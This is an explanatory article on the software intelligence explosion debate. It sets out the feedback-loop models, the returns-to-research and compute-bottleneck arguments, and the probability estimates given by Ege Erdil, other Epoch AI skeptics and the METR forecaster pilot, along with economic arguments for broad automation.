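# Low probability estimates of a software intelligence explosion: Epoch AI researchers, economists and other skeptics

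## What is a software intelligence explosion?

A software intelligence explosion is a runaway speed-up in AI progress caused by AI systems improving AI software while the stock of computer chips stays roughly fixed. Many writers call it a "software-only singularity". It is hypothetical, and the researchers who have modeled it disagree about how likely it is.

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and said it would leave human intelligence far behind.

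Good's argument does not separate a machine's software from its hardware. The difference matters because new chip factories take years to build, whereas a lab can put a better algorithm to work on the chips it already owns. An explosion that needed no new chips could therefore run its course within months. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, adds a practical worry. Most proposals for governing AI track or limit computing power, and that yardstick would go out of date quickly if software alone were driving progress. (Forethought is a research organization that studies the arrival of very capable AI.)

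### How the loop works

"Software" here means everything that makes an AI system better apart from more computing power. It includes the neural network's design, the training method and data, later fine-tuning, and the "scaffolding" of ordinary code that lets a model use tools or work with other models. Software efficiency is how much capability a given amount of computing yields. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, compares two OpenAI models that took about the same amount of computing to train. The newer one, gpt-oss-20b, does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

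The loop starts when AI systems take over AI research: forming hypotheses, designing experiments, writing code and interpreting results. Their discoveries make AI software more efficient, so the same chips can run more copies of a model and the same amount of training compute can produce a more capable one. This larger and more capable AI workforce then finds the next improvement sooner.

The workforce could be large from the start, because training a model takes far more computing than running a copy of it. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that a lab that had trained a leading model could then run many copies of it on the same chips, probably hundreds of thousands, and they expected this to rise to many millions within a few years. But the first AI systems to match human experts might need thousands of seconds of computation to do what an expert does in one second of thought. In that case,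 ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts until efficiency gains reduced the computation needed.

None of this guarantees runaway progress, because improvements also get harder to find. Forethought's report illustrates this with a deliberately crude model. One AI researcher uses all the available chips and writes one paper a month. After two papers, efficiency doubles, so the same chips can run two AI researchers, and four after the next doubling. Whether progress speeds up depends on how many more papers each further doubling takes.

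| Papers needed for each doubling, compared with the last | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Course of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times as many | 2 months | 3 months | 4.5 months | Slows down ("fizzle") |
| 2 times as many | 2 months | 2 months | 2 months | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.5 times as many | 2 months | 1.5 months | about 1.1 months | Speeds up (explosion) |

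In the bottom row, the doubling times shrink so fast that the model predicts infinite efficiency after eight months. No real system could reach that, because physical limits would eventually slow progress. How much progress would happen first is an open question.

### Self-improvement without an explosion

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the broader idea that AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build even better ones. All three rows of the table are examples. A lab whose AI takes over only the programming may get just a one-time speed-up, after which research continues at a faster but steady pace. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill write that AI improves AI in any case, and that people disagree about whether the improvements come fast enough to cause an explosion.

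Some RSI is already under way. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, credited Claude in May 2026 with 80% of the code the company merged into its software. METR, which evaluates AI systems, then studied the company's progress at Anthropic's request. It estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and it attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. Salvaggio objects that such benchmarks favor tasks whose answers a computer can check, which may not be the tasks that hold research back. Even if the estimate is correct, a doubling of the pace shows only that the loop exists. It is consistent with every row of the table, because one speedup doesn't show whether the next will take more or less time.

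### What a runaway needs

The feedback loop keeps accelerating only if AI can do all of the research, each software improvement leads to enough further progress, and the fixed supply of computing power does not become the limit.

It matters whether AI can do the whole research job, because any tasks left to people limit how fast research can go. If people still do a tenth of the work at their old speed and AI does the rest instantly, research goes at most ten times faster, however good the AI becomes at its share. People could concentrate on the remaining tasks, so the gain might still be large, but AI progress would not keep accelerating itself. Eth and Davidson therefore start their analysis at the point where AI can replace any research employee who works remotely. Skeptics reply that this point is very hard to reach. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from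 R&D*, an essay by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, argues that research requires much more than abstract reasoning, and that AI able to do all of it could also do most other jobs.

Whether automated research makes software progress accelerate depends on the returns to research effort, written as r. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort (all the effort spent so far) doubles. If r is 2, for example, doubling cumulative effort quadruples efficiency. Once research is automated, efficiency determines the size of the research workforce. Progress then accelerates if r is above 1, because each round of research adds more than enough capacity to offset the growing difficulty of the next, and slows if r is below 1. Published estimates of r for AI software fall both above and below 1.

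Someone who expects r to be below 1 can still expect a period of fast change before progress slows. Forethought's report describes a case in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. Each later doubling takes about 35% longer than the one before, but software improves some 30-fold in a little under a year before the slowdown becomes pronounced. The report roughly compares this to the recent yearly improvement of leading systems from software and hardware combined.

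The threshold at 1 also depends on the assumption that research needs only effort. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* instead models research as needing both cognitive labor, which grows as software improves, and experimental compute, which stays constant. Experimental compute is the computing power that a lab spends on testing research ideas, as opposed to serving users or training its final models. Labs need it because reasoning alone often cannot show whether an idea will work, and some ideas work only in large models. For example, the Epoch AI essay on software progress suggests that training a model as small as GPT-2, the 2019 predecessor of GPT-3, to reason step by step would plausibly have been a waste of time.

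How much a fixed supply of experimental compute limits research depends on how well labor can replace it. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. If σ is below 1, a lab that keeps adding AI researchers without adding chips gets less and less from each one, and its rate of research approaches a ceiling set by the chips. If σ is exactly 1, there is no ceiling, but the lack of additional compute still reduces the effect of each added researcher, so the loop needs a higher r to take off. If σ is above 1, labor can largely replace compute.

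Nobody has a good direct measurement of σ for AI research. Erdil and Barnett infer from other industries that it is probably low enough to stop an explosion early. Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments each year.

Training time is a related obstacle. A lab usually has to train a new model to benefit from a better training method, and training a leading model takes months. Eth and Davidson expect this to delay an explosion rather than prevent one, because a lab can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. If training became 30 times more efficient, the lab could cut training time to a third and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a stronger model.

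### The wider loops through chips

AI could also speed up its own progress through hardware. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes two such loops alongside the software loop. In the chip technology loop, AI does the design and research work of companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML, so that existing factories produce better chips. Those chips run more capable AI, which then designs even better chips. It takes many months to fit new technology into factories and then produce a stock of the new chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and operate the factories themselves, and even mine the raw materials. This loop is the slowest to start because new factories take years to build.

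The production loop, in which robots build more robots, may be the hardest to stop. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so as long as resources last, production can keep growing at a steady rate without any new ideas, and any improvement in the robots makes growth accelerate. Software research may not sustain its own growth in this way, because each new idea may take more effort to find than the last. Forethought therefore estimates about a 50% chance that the software loop would accelerate by itself and about a 90% chance that all three loops together would, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation or war. A person can doubt a software intelligence explosion and still expect a slower, more industrial explosion, and several of the best-known skeptics hold roughly this view.

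### The people in the debate

Many of the skeptical arguments come from current and former staff of Epoch AI. Tamay Besiroglu co-founded it, and Erdil and Barnett worked there as researchers. In 2025 the three founded Mechanize, a company that builds simulated workplaces and tests for AI systems. It ultimately aims to automate all knowledge work, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize’s technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026). Besiroglu joined Google DeepMind in August 2026, and Google completed its deal to hire Mechanize staff by September, according to Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026).

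Mechanize founders Erdil and Besiroglu find an intelligence explosion implausible but are convinced that the economy will come to double every year or two, according to Metacast's listing for *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, their interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. They expect this growth to come from broad automation, the use of AI for ordinary work across the whole economy. They also had a commercial stake in such automation.

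Much of the relevant writing appeared in Epoch's newsletter, *Gradient Updates*, which Erdil led at its launch (Erdil 2024, *Announcing Gradient Updates*). Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates* page says that these essays state their writers' views, which the institute as a whole does not necessarily endorse, and contrasts them with Epoch's formal reports and papers. The formal work is more agnostic. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* summarizes a paper that estimated r for several kinds of software and found that an explosion was possible but that the evidence for it was not strong. Eth and Davidson base their case for an explosion partly on the same estimates, so the two camps disagree more about what the data leave out than about the data themselves.

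Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, are a different kind of skeptic. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, and they expect its effects to unfold over decades. They attribute much of the delay to slow diffusion, the spread of a technology into use after its invention, so they also doubt the explosive economic growth that the Mechanize founders predict.

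Proponents include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who thinks a rapid software explosion is likely, summarized the scenario's reasoning in a comment on the newsletter Interconnects. In his summary, AI first learns to do all research engineering, which the scenario calls the "superhuman coder" level. From there, people working without AI help might need about five years to build AI that can do all AI research, but the superhuman coders shorten that time. Davidson's group at Forethought has done much of the proponents' mathematical modeling, and its conclusions are more guarded. Eth and Davidson call an explosion on fixed hardware "at least decently likely" if society does not act to prevent it, and add that no one can be confident either way.

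## What probabilities have the skeptics stated?

Ege Erdil appears to be the only well-known skeptic who has given a probability for a software intelligence explosion. In April 2025 he put it at about 10% for a ten-year period, and in November 2026 at 10–20% for a three-year period. Other skeptics have used words such as "unlikely", and a small panel of forecasters has estimated the chance of a related event. These estimates can't simply be ranked from most to least skeptical, because they concern different events over different periods.

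### Erdil's estimate of April 2025

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) estimated about a 10% chance that progress in AI algorithms would speed up tenfold at some point in the next decade. To count, the speedup had to last at least a few consecutive months, with the stock of computing power at most doubling.

The limit on computing power is loose enough that the event would still count if labs kept buying chips as usual for a few months. Erdil and Barnett had written a month earlier, in their Epoch AI essay on broad automation, that compute for AI experiments was growing three- to fourfold a year, which means it doubled every six to eight months. The event would also count if the acceleration soon died out, as it would if r, the returns to research effort, were below 1.

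Erdil put the chance of an explosion at 10% after weighing three objections: the job of an AI researcher is hard to automate, research needs experimental compute and data as well as thought, and many software advances seem to work only in large models. Erdil conceded that these arguments "are not very strong" and said an explosion is about as likely as not if they fail.

If an explosion can happen only when all the objections fail, and then has an even chance, Erdil's overall estimate of 10% implies that he gave the objections about a 20% chance of all failing. Several weak arguments can together justify being about 80% confident that at least one of them is right. For example, three independent objections that each had a 40% chance of being right would all fail only about 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). Erdil's objections overlap, since two of them concern compute, so his actual reasoning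 was probably less tidy than this calculation.

The 10% also looks larger compared with another forecast in the essay. Erdil gave about a 30% chance that AI would be able to do all remote work within ten years, with a median estimate of about 20 years. A software explosion would probably lead to AI fully automating remote work soon afterwards. If so, an explosion would occur in about a third of the cases in which AI can do all remote work within ten years.

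### Erdil's estimate of November 2026

*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), published on 27 November 2026, is a conversation between Kokotajlo and Erdil, who by then worked at Google DeepMind. Erdil thought it "maybe" 10–20% likely that, over the next three years, a feedback loop would deliver something like ten years of progress in six months. The loop would run on fixed compute and a roughly fixed amount of real (non-synthetic) data, and would continue "for many orders of magnitude" before fizzling out. Erdil said the evidence did not justify a high credence. Kokotajlo put the probability at over 50%.

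Patel's written introduction states the estimate differently, putting Erdil at "around 20%" for an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. That deadline was about 25 months away, whereas Erdil had spoken of three years. The introduction also specifies how capable the AI becomes, where Erdil had specified how fast it improves, and it leaves out the condition that compute stays fixed. An explosion in mid-2029 would fit Erdil's description but miss Patel's deadline, while AI that overtook human experts in 2028 with the help of many new chips might fit only Patel's description.

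Erdil's own words are better evidence of what he believes than the summary is. The difference matters because the summary is easy to quote. Taken literally, 20% in 25 months is about 10% a year, well above the yearly rate that Erdil's spoken range implies.

### Has Erdil become less skeptical?

The two estimates are easier to compare as yearly chances. If the chance is the same every year, a total chance P over n years corresponds to a yearly chance of 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n).

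| Erdil's estimate | Total chance | Period | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 10% | 10 years | About 1% |
| November 2026, low end | 10% | 3 years | About 3.5% |
| November 2026, high end | 20% | 3 years | About 7% |

By this calculation, the yearly chance rose three- to sevenfold. The calculation assumes a constant rate, which is a simplification that Erdil's view in 2025 did not suggest. Erdil then expected full automation of remote work in about 20 years, and so presumably put most of the ten-year risk near the end of the decade. The later three-year period also falls entirely within the earlier ten-year one. If both estimates refer to the same event, the original 10% covered those three years and seven others, so even the low end of the new range would imply an increase unless Erdil had expected almost all of the risk to fall in those three years.

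But the events were different. If "a few consecutive months" means three, progress at ten times the normal pace over that period equals two and a half years of ordinary progress. Ten years of progress in six months requires twenty times the normal pace and four times as much total progress. The gap in software efficiency is much wider. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. At that rate, two and a half years of progress would multiply efficiency by about 16, and ten years would multiply it by about 59,000.

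If the definitions are taken literally, Erdil gave a higher yearly chance to a more extreme event, so Erdil's view changed more than the yearly rates suggest. The new condition about data also implies a larger change, since every added condition makes an event less likely. The comparison is uncertain, though, because Erdil wrote the first definition with some care and improvised the second in conversation, ending it with "or whatever, something like this". Patel had also opened the topic by asking about "extreme superintelligence", and the 10–20% may partly answer that question. If Erdil had a milder speed-up in mind, some of the apparent shift comes from the definition.

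Another of Erdil's forecasts moved slightly in the same direction. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he expected AI that could do everything a remote worker does around 2045. By November 2026, his median for "full automation" was 2040. Erdil has probably become less skeptical about the next few years, but the two credences do not show by how much.

### Estimates in words

Erdil and Barnett give no percentage in their March 2025 Epoch AI essay. They conclude that a software-only or "software-biased" singularity should by default be considered "an unlikely outcome rather than a likely one". They set no time limit and do not specify how much faster progress would have to be. They consider a software-only singularity about as likely as not if researcher effort is the only input to research, but they think that assumption is most likely incorrect.

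In April, Erdil used almost the same phrase, "about as likely as not", but under a different condition. The March estimate assumed that research needs nothing except effort, while the April one assumed that all of Erdil's objections fail, including the objection that AI cannot easily take over the researcher's job. Neither is an overall estimate of even odds.

Besiroglu's best-known remark on the subject is also conditional. In the 2025 interview, Patel asked how likely a software-only singularity would be if artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people at all kinds of tasks, arrived in 2027. Besiroglu answered "Quite high", because so early a date leaves little time to add computing power, and most of the improvement would have to come from software. Patel had been treating the arrival date and the likelihood of a singularity as independent.

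The answer is therefore very weak evidence of how likely Besiroglu thought an explosion was overall. In the same interview, he said he expected remote work to be fully automated only about five years before Erdil's date of 2045, which makes AGI in 2027 very unlikely. As a hypothetical example, if he had given AGI in 2027 a 5% chance and a software-only singularity a 70% chance in that case (he stated neither figure), this route would have added only 3.5 percentage points to his overall probability.

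### The forecasters' pilot survey

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot survey on the acceleration of AI research (METR, 2025). They questioned eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events in general. The median estimate of the chance of a threefold acceleration before 2029 was 20% among the specialists and 8% among the superforecasters.

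The survey measured progress in effective compute, which combines hardware and software. If a new model uses twice as much compute as an old one, and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. The forecasters had to say whether effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the beginning of 2018 to the beginning of 2024.

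The event is in one respect broader than a software intelligence explosion, because a sudden increase in chip purchases could cause it without any feedback loop in software. However, both groups thought a large acceleration in physical computing power was unlikely, and they expected any speed-up to come mostly from improvements made after a model's initial training.

If hardware and software normally contribute equally to effective compute, one unit each per year, and hardware keeps its usual pace, a threefold acceleration would require software to improve five times as fast as usual. The total would rise from two units a year to six, with five coming from software. Software would have to keep up this pace for two years, which amounts to ten years of ordinary software progress. This pace is slower than in Erdil's 2025 definition, but the total progress is greater than that definition requires.

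The pilot also asked how the forecasts would change if AI did better than human researchers on open-ended research projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose from 8% to 18%, and the specialists' rose from 20% to 20.5%. The gap between the groups shrank from 12 percentage points to 2.5, so METR concluded that most of their disagreement was about whether AI would become able to do such projects. The groups disagreed again under a stronger condition, in which a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. The specialists then thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more doubtful.

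Eighteen people are too few to represent expert opinion, and METR warned that the eight specialists were not typical of AI experts. Only five of them had research experience in machine learning or a relevant advanced degree. Written explanations also suggested that some participants understood the question differently.

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cited the pilot as evidence that experts disagree about whether automated research could dramatically accelerate AI. It describes the event as six years of advancement in two and says that forecasters' estimates rose to 18% under the condition about month-long projects, but that figure is for the superforecasters only. No larger round of the survey appears to have followed. The forecasts predate METR's study of Anthropic's progress. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that many people revised their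 AI timelines in response to that study, so the same panel might give different answers now.

### The estimates side by side

| Who and when | Event | Period | Condition | Stated chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Barnett, Epoch AI, March 2025 | Software-only or software-biased singularity | None given | None | "Unlikely outcome" |
| Erdil and Barnett, Epoch AI, March 2025 | Software-only singularity | None given | Researcher effort is the only input | About as likely as not |
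| Erdil, April 2025 | Algorithmic progress ten times faster for a few months; compute stock at most doubles | Ten years | None | About 10% |
| Erdil, April 2025 | Software-only singularity | None given | Erdil's objections fail | About as likely as not |
| Besiroglu, speaking to Patel, 2025 | Software-only singularity | None given | AGI arrives in 2027 | "Quite high" |
| Specialists in the METR pilot, August 2025 | Six years' growth in effective compute within two years | Before 2029 | None | 20% |
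| Specialists in the METR pilot, August 2025 | Same event | Before 2029 | AI beats human researchers on month-long projects | 20.5% |
| Superforecasters in the METR pilot, August 2025 | Same event | Before 2029 | None | 8% |
| Superforecasters in the METR pilot, August 2025 | Same event | Before 2029 | AI beats human researchers on month-long projects | 18% |
| Erdil, speaking to Patel, November 2026 | About ten years of progress in six months on fixed compute | Three years | None | 10–20% |
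| Patel's summary of Erdil, November 2026 | Explosion that yields AI more competent than any human expert | Before 2029 | None | Around 20% |

### How much the definition matters

A looser question can produce a much higher number. The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* cites a 2023 survey of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. In that survey, 53% of respondents thought an intelligence explosion at least 50% likely. The 53% is a share of respondents, not a probability. The survey question described an explosion in which AI automates most research and development and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster in under five years. That definition covers all technology and does not require the stock of chips to stay fixed. Erdil and Barnett could accept much of it, given what they expect from broad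 automation.

At the other extreme, Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. That can happen only in a model, so for real events they prefer "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI is enough to make progress speed up while human labor, training compute and other outside inputs stay constant. The second term could describe a gentle acceleration that never came near Erdil's tenfold threshold.

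Forecasters also mix up different stages. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, distinguishes the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher" that can take over AI research from later milestones, such as AI that can do all white-collar work or the point when people can no longer change course. Mowshowitz put the probability of the first somewhat below 50% for 2027 and expects such a system to lead quickly to more capable ones, which Erdil disputes. Someone could therefore agree with Mowshowitz about when AI will automate research and still assign a low probability to an explosion.

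### Skeptics who give no number

Current Epoch AI staff have been reluctant to state a probability. In September 2026, Jean-Stanislas Denain, who leads the institute's insights team, discussed the evidence with Lambert (2026) in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness*. Denain was most struck by an OpenAI chart showing researchers' spending on Codex, the company's coding agent, doubling every month. That suggested the researchers were getting a lot of value from it, although they might have switched from ChatGPT, which the chart left out. Denain did not consider this strong evidence of a software intelligence explosion within six months. That view is compatible with almost any probability over ten years, and Denain also thought the public evidence already justified taking the feedback loop seriously.

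Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill come closest to judging how likely an explosion is. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, they say that their estimates of r, taken at face value, make one "quite plausible" or at least hard to rule out. But they list many problems with the data and the model, so they do not turn the estimates into a probability. Jaime Sevilla, who co-founded Epoch, gave feedback on their essay but does not appear to have published a probability either.

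Epoch staff do make numerical forecasts about narrower questions. In Epoch AI's essay *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), a staff member tried to hand three work tasks to AI agents and forecast when they would succeed. The writer gave AI a 5% chance of producing a publishable newsletter article from supplied data, with two rounds of feedback, by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by about late 2028 or early 2029. For rebuilding an interactive website about a complex economic model, the writer's estimates were 10% by the end of 2026 and 50% by late 2027. The writer warns that success on all three tasks would not mean that AI could do the whole job, let alone that AI research would accelerate.

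Two percentages from Cunningham and colleagues, whose team includes Phil Trammell of Epoch AI, describe how much AI progress speeds up AI research, not the probability of an explosion. They estimate that since coding agents came into use, each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of how capable AI models are, has raised the productivity of AI research by about 9%. Acceleration would sustain itself only if that figure were at least 15%. They base this threshold on their estimate that multiplying algorithmic efficiency by about 2.7 raises the index by 6.5 points. If research effort translates into efficiency one for one, as they assume, each point must contribute at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. On these numbers the feedback loop has about 60% of the strength it needs, which does not mean a 60% chance of an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation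 very rough, add that the 9% appears to be rising, and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Economists more often give numbers for economic growth than for the pace of AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust probability estimates for unprecedented events and give none for a software intelligence explosion.

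## Why might broad automation matter more than automated AI research?

Erdil and Barnett doubt that automated AI research will cause an intelligence explosion on its own, but they still expect AI to transform the economy. In their March 2025 Epoch AI essay, they argued that research contributes less to economic growth than most people assume, so AI will create most of its value by doing ordinary work. They were disagreeing with the heads of three leading labs, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had all presented faster research as a main benefit of AI. Altman expected AI's effect on science to surpass all its other effects.

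Their numbers are fairly good evidence for their view of where most of the value will lie, but much weaker evidence of which work AI will take over first. An intelligence explosion depends on that order.

### How much growth comes from research

Labor productivity is output per hour of work. It can rise when workers get more equipment, which economists call capital deepening. It can also rise when the economy produces more with the same labor and equipment, which is growth in total factor productivity (TFP). New technology raises TFP, but so do better management, practice on the job and the spread of know-how between firms.

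US labor productivity grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022, and total factor productivity (TFP) by about 0.8%. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that research paid for by private firms contributed only about 0.2 percentage points a year. Public research accounts for only a quarter of research spending, but its benefits may spread more widely. Erdil and Barnett credit it with about another 0.2 points, using an estimate by the economists Fieldhouse and Mertens. By these estimates, public and private research together explain about half of TFP growth and about 20% of labor productivity growth.

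| Source of US labor productivity growth, 1988–2022 | Points per year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Private research | About 0.2 | About 10% |
| Public research | About 0.2 | About 10% |
| Capital deepening | About 0.95 | About 50% |
| Everything else, such as better management and learning by doing | About 0.55 | About 30% |
| Total | About 1.9 | 100% |

Capital deepening contributes about five times as much to labor productivity growth as private research does. The US also spends about five times as much on capital investment, at about $5 trillion a year compared with $1 trillion for private research.

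Erdil and Barnett compare how much output would rise with more labor and with more research. The labor elasticity of output, which is the percentage by which output rises when labor rises by 1%, is about 0.6 in the US. They think this is probably about five times the figure for research, which would put research at about 0.12. If these values held for large changes, doubling all labor would raise output by about 52%, while doubling research would raise it by about 9%. Employers also spend about 20 times as much on labor in general as on research labor. Erdil and Barnett's rule of thumb is that the most valuable thing to automate is whatever currently accounts for the most spending in the economy.

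The 0.6 figure would not hold for very large changes. If AI multiplied labor a hundredfold while the stock of buildings and machines stayed the same, workers would soon have too few of them to work with. Erdil and Barnett allow for this by assuming that the larger economy would reinvest its output in capital.

Erdil and Barnett also consider whether the data understate the importance of research. Firms may spend little on it because most of the benefit goes to others, or because research teams duplicate each other's work. Erdil and Barnett think this is possible, but note that TFP varies between places and periods for many reasons besides research. Even if research caused all TFP growth, as the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues assumed in 2020, the elasticity for research spending would be about 0.3, half that of labor.

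### The general automation explosion

In today's economy, firms can use their profits to buy more machines but cannot produce more people, so each extra machine tends to add less than the one before. AI that could do most jobs would remove this limit, because firms could build computers and robots to do the work of additional employees, and the larger economy could then build still more of them. Erdil and Barnett also expect increasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling labor and capital more than doubles output, partly because people and firms learn by doing. Growth would then accelerate, perhaps to ten times today's rate or more.

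They call this the "general automation explosion". They expect AI to take on more kinds of work gradually, mainly because companies keep adding computing power, and they expect several highly disruptive waves of job automation before any explosion in growth or technology. Even once AI can do all research, they expect it to speed up science mainly by doing other work, such as building the infrastructure that experiments need.

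Besiroglu made a similar point in 2025, when he told Patel that talk of an intelligence explosion is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Mechanical power increased enormously, but agriculture, transport, law, finance and cities changed at the same time, and Besiroglu thinks these changes may have mattered as much. By this analogy, very intelligent AI would be one part of a wider transformation.

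Patel asked whether the growth had to be so broad, since a company could put robot factories in a desert, have them build more robot factories, and leave the rest of the economy much as it was. Erdil found this much more plausible than a software-only singularity, because the robots would add hardware, but still thought it an inefficient way to grow. Chipmaking depends on materials and suppliers all over the world, which an isolated economy would have to duplicate. AI developers also rely on data that the whole economy has produced, including decades of text on the internet, and Erdil expects them to need similarly broad data for new skills. Companies get such data by putting AI to work in many places.

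### From NVIDIA's revenue to 2045

This view of growth is one reason Erdil's timelines are long. If growth can accelerate only after AI has automated much of the economy, the acceleration comes too late to speed up that automation, so the date of automation depends on existing trends. In April 2025, Erdil thought NVIDIA's revenue was probably the best trend to extrapolate, because the company reports it every quarter and sells chips to both AI labs and large technology companies.

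Erdil first estimated the revenue that would correspond to fully automating remote work. Labor receives about 60% of US output, and the economists Dingel and Neiman found that jobs people can do from home account for 46% of US wages. Those jobs therefore pay about $7.4 trillion a year. The US produces about a quarter of world output, so multiplying by four gives roughly $30 trillion worldwide. Erdil reduced this to $20 trillion because most other countries have fewer such jobs.

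Buyers spent about $100 billion on NVIDIA's processors in 2024. To reach $20 trillion, spending would have to grow 200-fold, which is between seven and eight doublings. Erdil's extrapolation, which assumes no slowdown, estimates that this would take seven to eight years.

Erdil expected growth to slow. Since early 2023, NVIDIA's annualized revenue had grown by roughly $20 billion each quarter, and at that pace it would take about 250 years to reach $20 trillion. Erdil thought this much too pessimistic and assumed a milder slowdown, in which the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling. Each doubling then takes about 43% longer than the last. If the first took a year, seven doublings would take about 26 years.

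The precedent was the internet industry, whose worldwide revenue grew from less than $1 billion in 1990 to $800 billion in 2000, doubling about once a year. Since then, it has doubled at most twice more after inflation.

Erdil also compared AI's total computing power with that of human brains. Assuming one brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, all of NVIDIA's data-center chips at the end of 2024 matched only about four million brains. If chips kept getting cheaper at the usual rate, in 20 years $10 trillion a year would buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains. This comparison matters only if AI needs about as much computation as a person to do the same work. Erdil expected it to need at least that much at first, because its advantage over people shrinks on harder tasks. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about 1,000 times faster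 at translation, but less than ten times faster at the kind of online research that OpenAI's Deep Research tool does.

In the 2025 interview, Besiroglu made a rougher argument based on the previous decade, when AI had gained about one major ability, such as fluent language or abstract reasoning, for every thousandfold increase in training compute. He thought training compute could grow only another thousand- to ten-thousandfold before its cost became a sizeable share of world output. At the old rate, that would yield little more than one new ability, but he listed several that might still be missing, including working coherently over long periods and fully understanding images and sound.

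The revenue forecast depends heavily on the threshold. A $20 trillion threshold assumes that buyers would spend as much on NVIDIA's chips as employers now pay in wages for all remote work. One critic in an online discussion of Erdil's essay assumed instead that AI companies would capture a tenth of that value. Their revenue at the time was about $20 billion a year and tripling annually, so it would reach $2 trillion in a little over four years. The critic gave only about a 30% chance that growth would stay that fast. Even so, equally simple assumptions can put full automation either four or eight years away.

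Erdil's 30% chance of full remote-work automation within ten years allowed for the possibility that revenue growth would barely slow. When his median moved from about 2045 to 2040, the expected wait fell from about 20 years to 14, and the passage of time accounted for only about a year and a half of that drop. The later date, which Patel reports, is for "full automation" and may also include physical work.

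Erdil also expected that within the next year AI would be able to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed and beat any video game on Steam, a large online store. In 2025 Besiroglu said that an AI finishing an arbitrary, unfamiliar Steam game would be a "substantial update" toward shorter timelines. Erdil now expects something close to that in 2027 and still expects full automation 13 years after that.

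### Would labs automate their own research first?

AI labs may automate their own research early even if research is a small part of the economy and not the most valuable use of AI worldwide. They would need enough automated researchers to speed up their work, and running those might take only a small part of the world's chips.

Erdil and Barnett's figures even suggest that research would be a good place to put the first AI workers. Raising all labor by 1% takes about 20 times as many workers as raising research labor by 1%, but they estimate that it adds only about five times as much to output. Each extra worker would then add roughly four times as much in research as elsewhere. This calculation is crude, because the elasticity covers research as a whole, not just its staff, and research takes longer to raise output. Returns would also diminish as more AI researchers were added, so most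 AI workers could still end up in other jobs, as Erdil and Barnett expect.

The fourfold advantage is a benefit to society, but Erdil and Barnett stress that a firm paying for research captures only a small part of that benefit in profits. They conclude that companies have less reason to use AI for research. The argument is weaker for AI labs than for most firms, because a lab can keep a better training method secret, at least for a while, and use it in its next model.

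Some critics who discussed the essay online doubted that past growth was a good guide, because the number of capable scientists, the years it takes to train them and the hours they can concentrate have always limited research. AI could relax all these limits at once. The growth accounts cannot show what would happen then, since research labor has never suddenly increased a thousandfold.

Others gave practical reasons for labs to automate their own research first. Human AI researchers are very expensive, so replacing them would pay even if the first AI replacements cost a lot to run. Labs understand this job better than any other and have years of internal code and records to train on. Few regulations require a person to do it. Mistakes also matter less in research than in surgery, because one very good idea can make up for many bad ones. A lab that automated its research could then use its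 automated researchers to automate other jobs, which might be cheaper than paying people to automate each job separately.

One critic accepted that broad automation might contribute more to growth but thought automated research would matter more strategically. A government in a military rivalry might prioritize AI, chip design and cyberattacks even if automating shops and offices would add more to national income.

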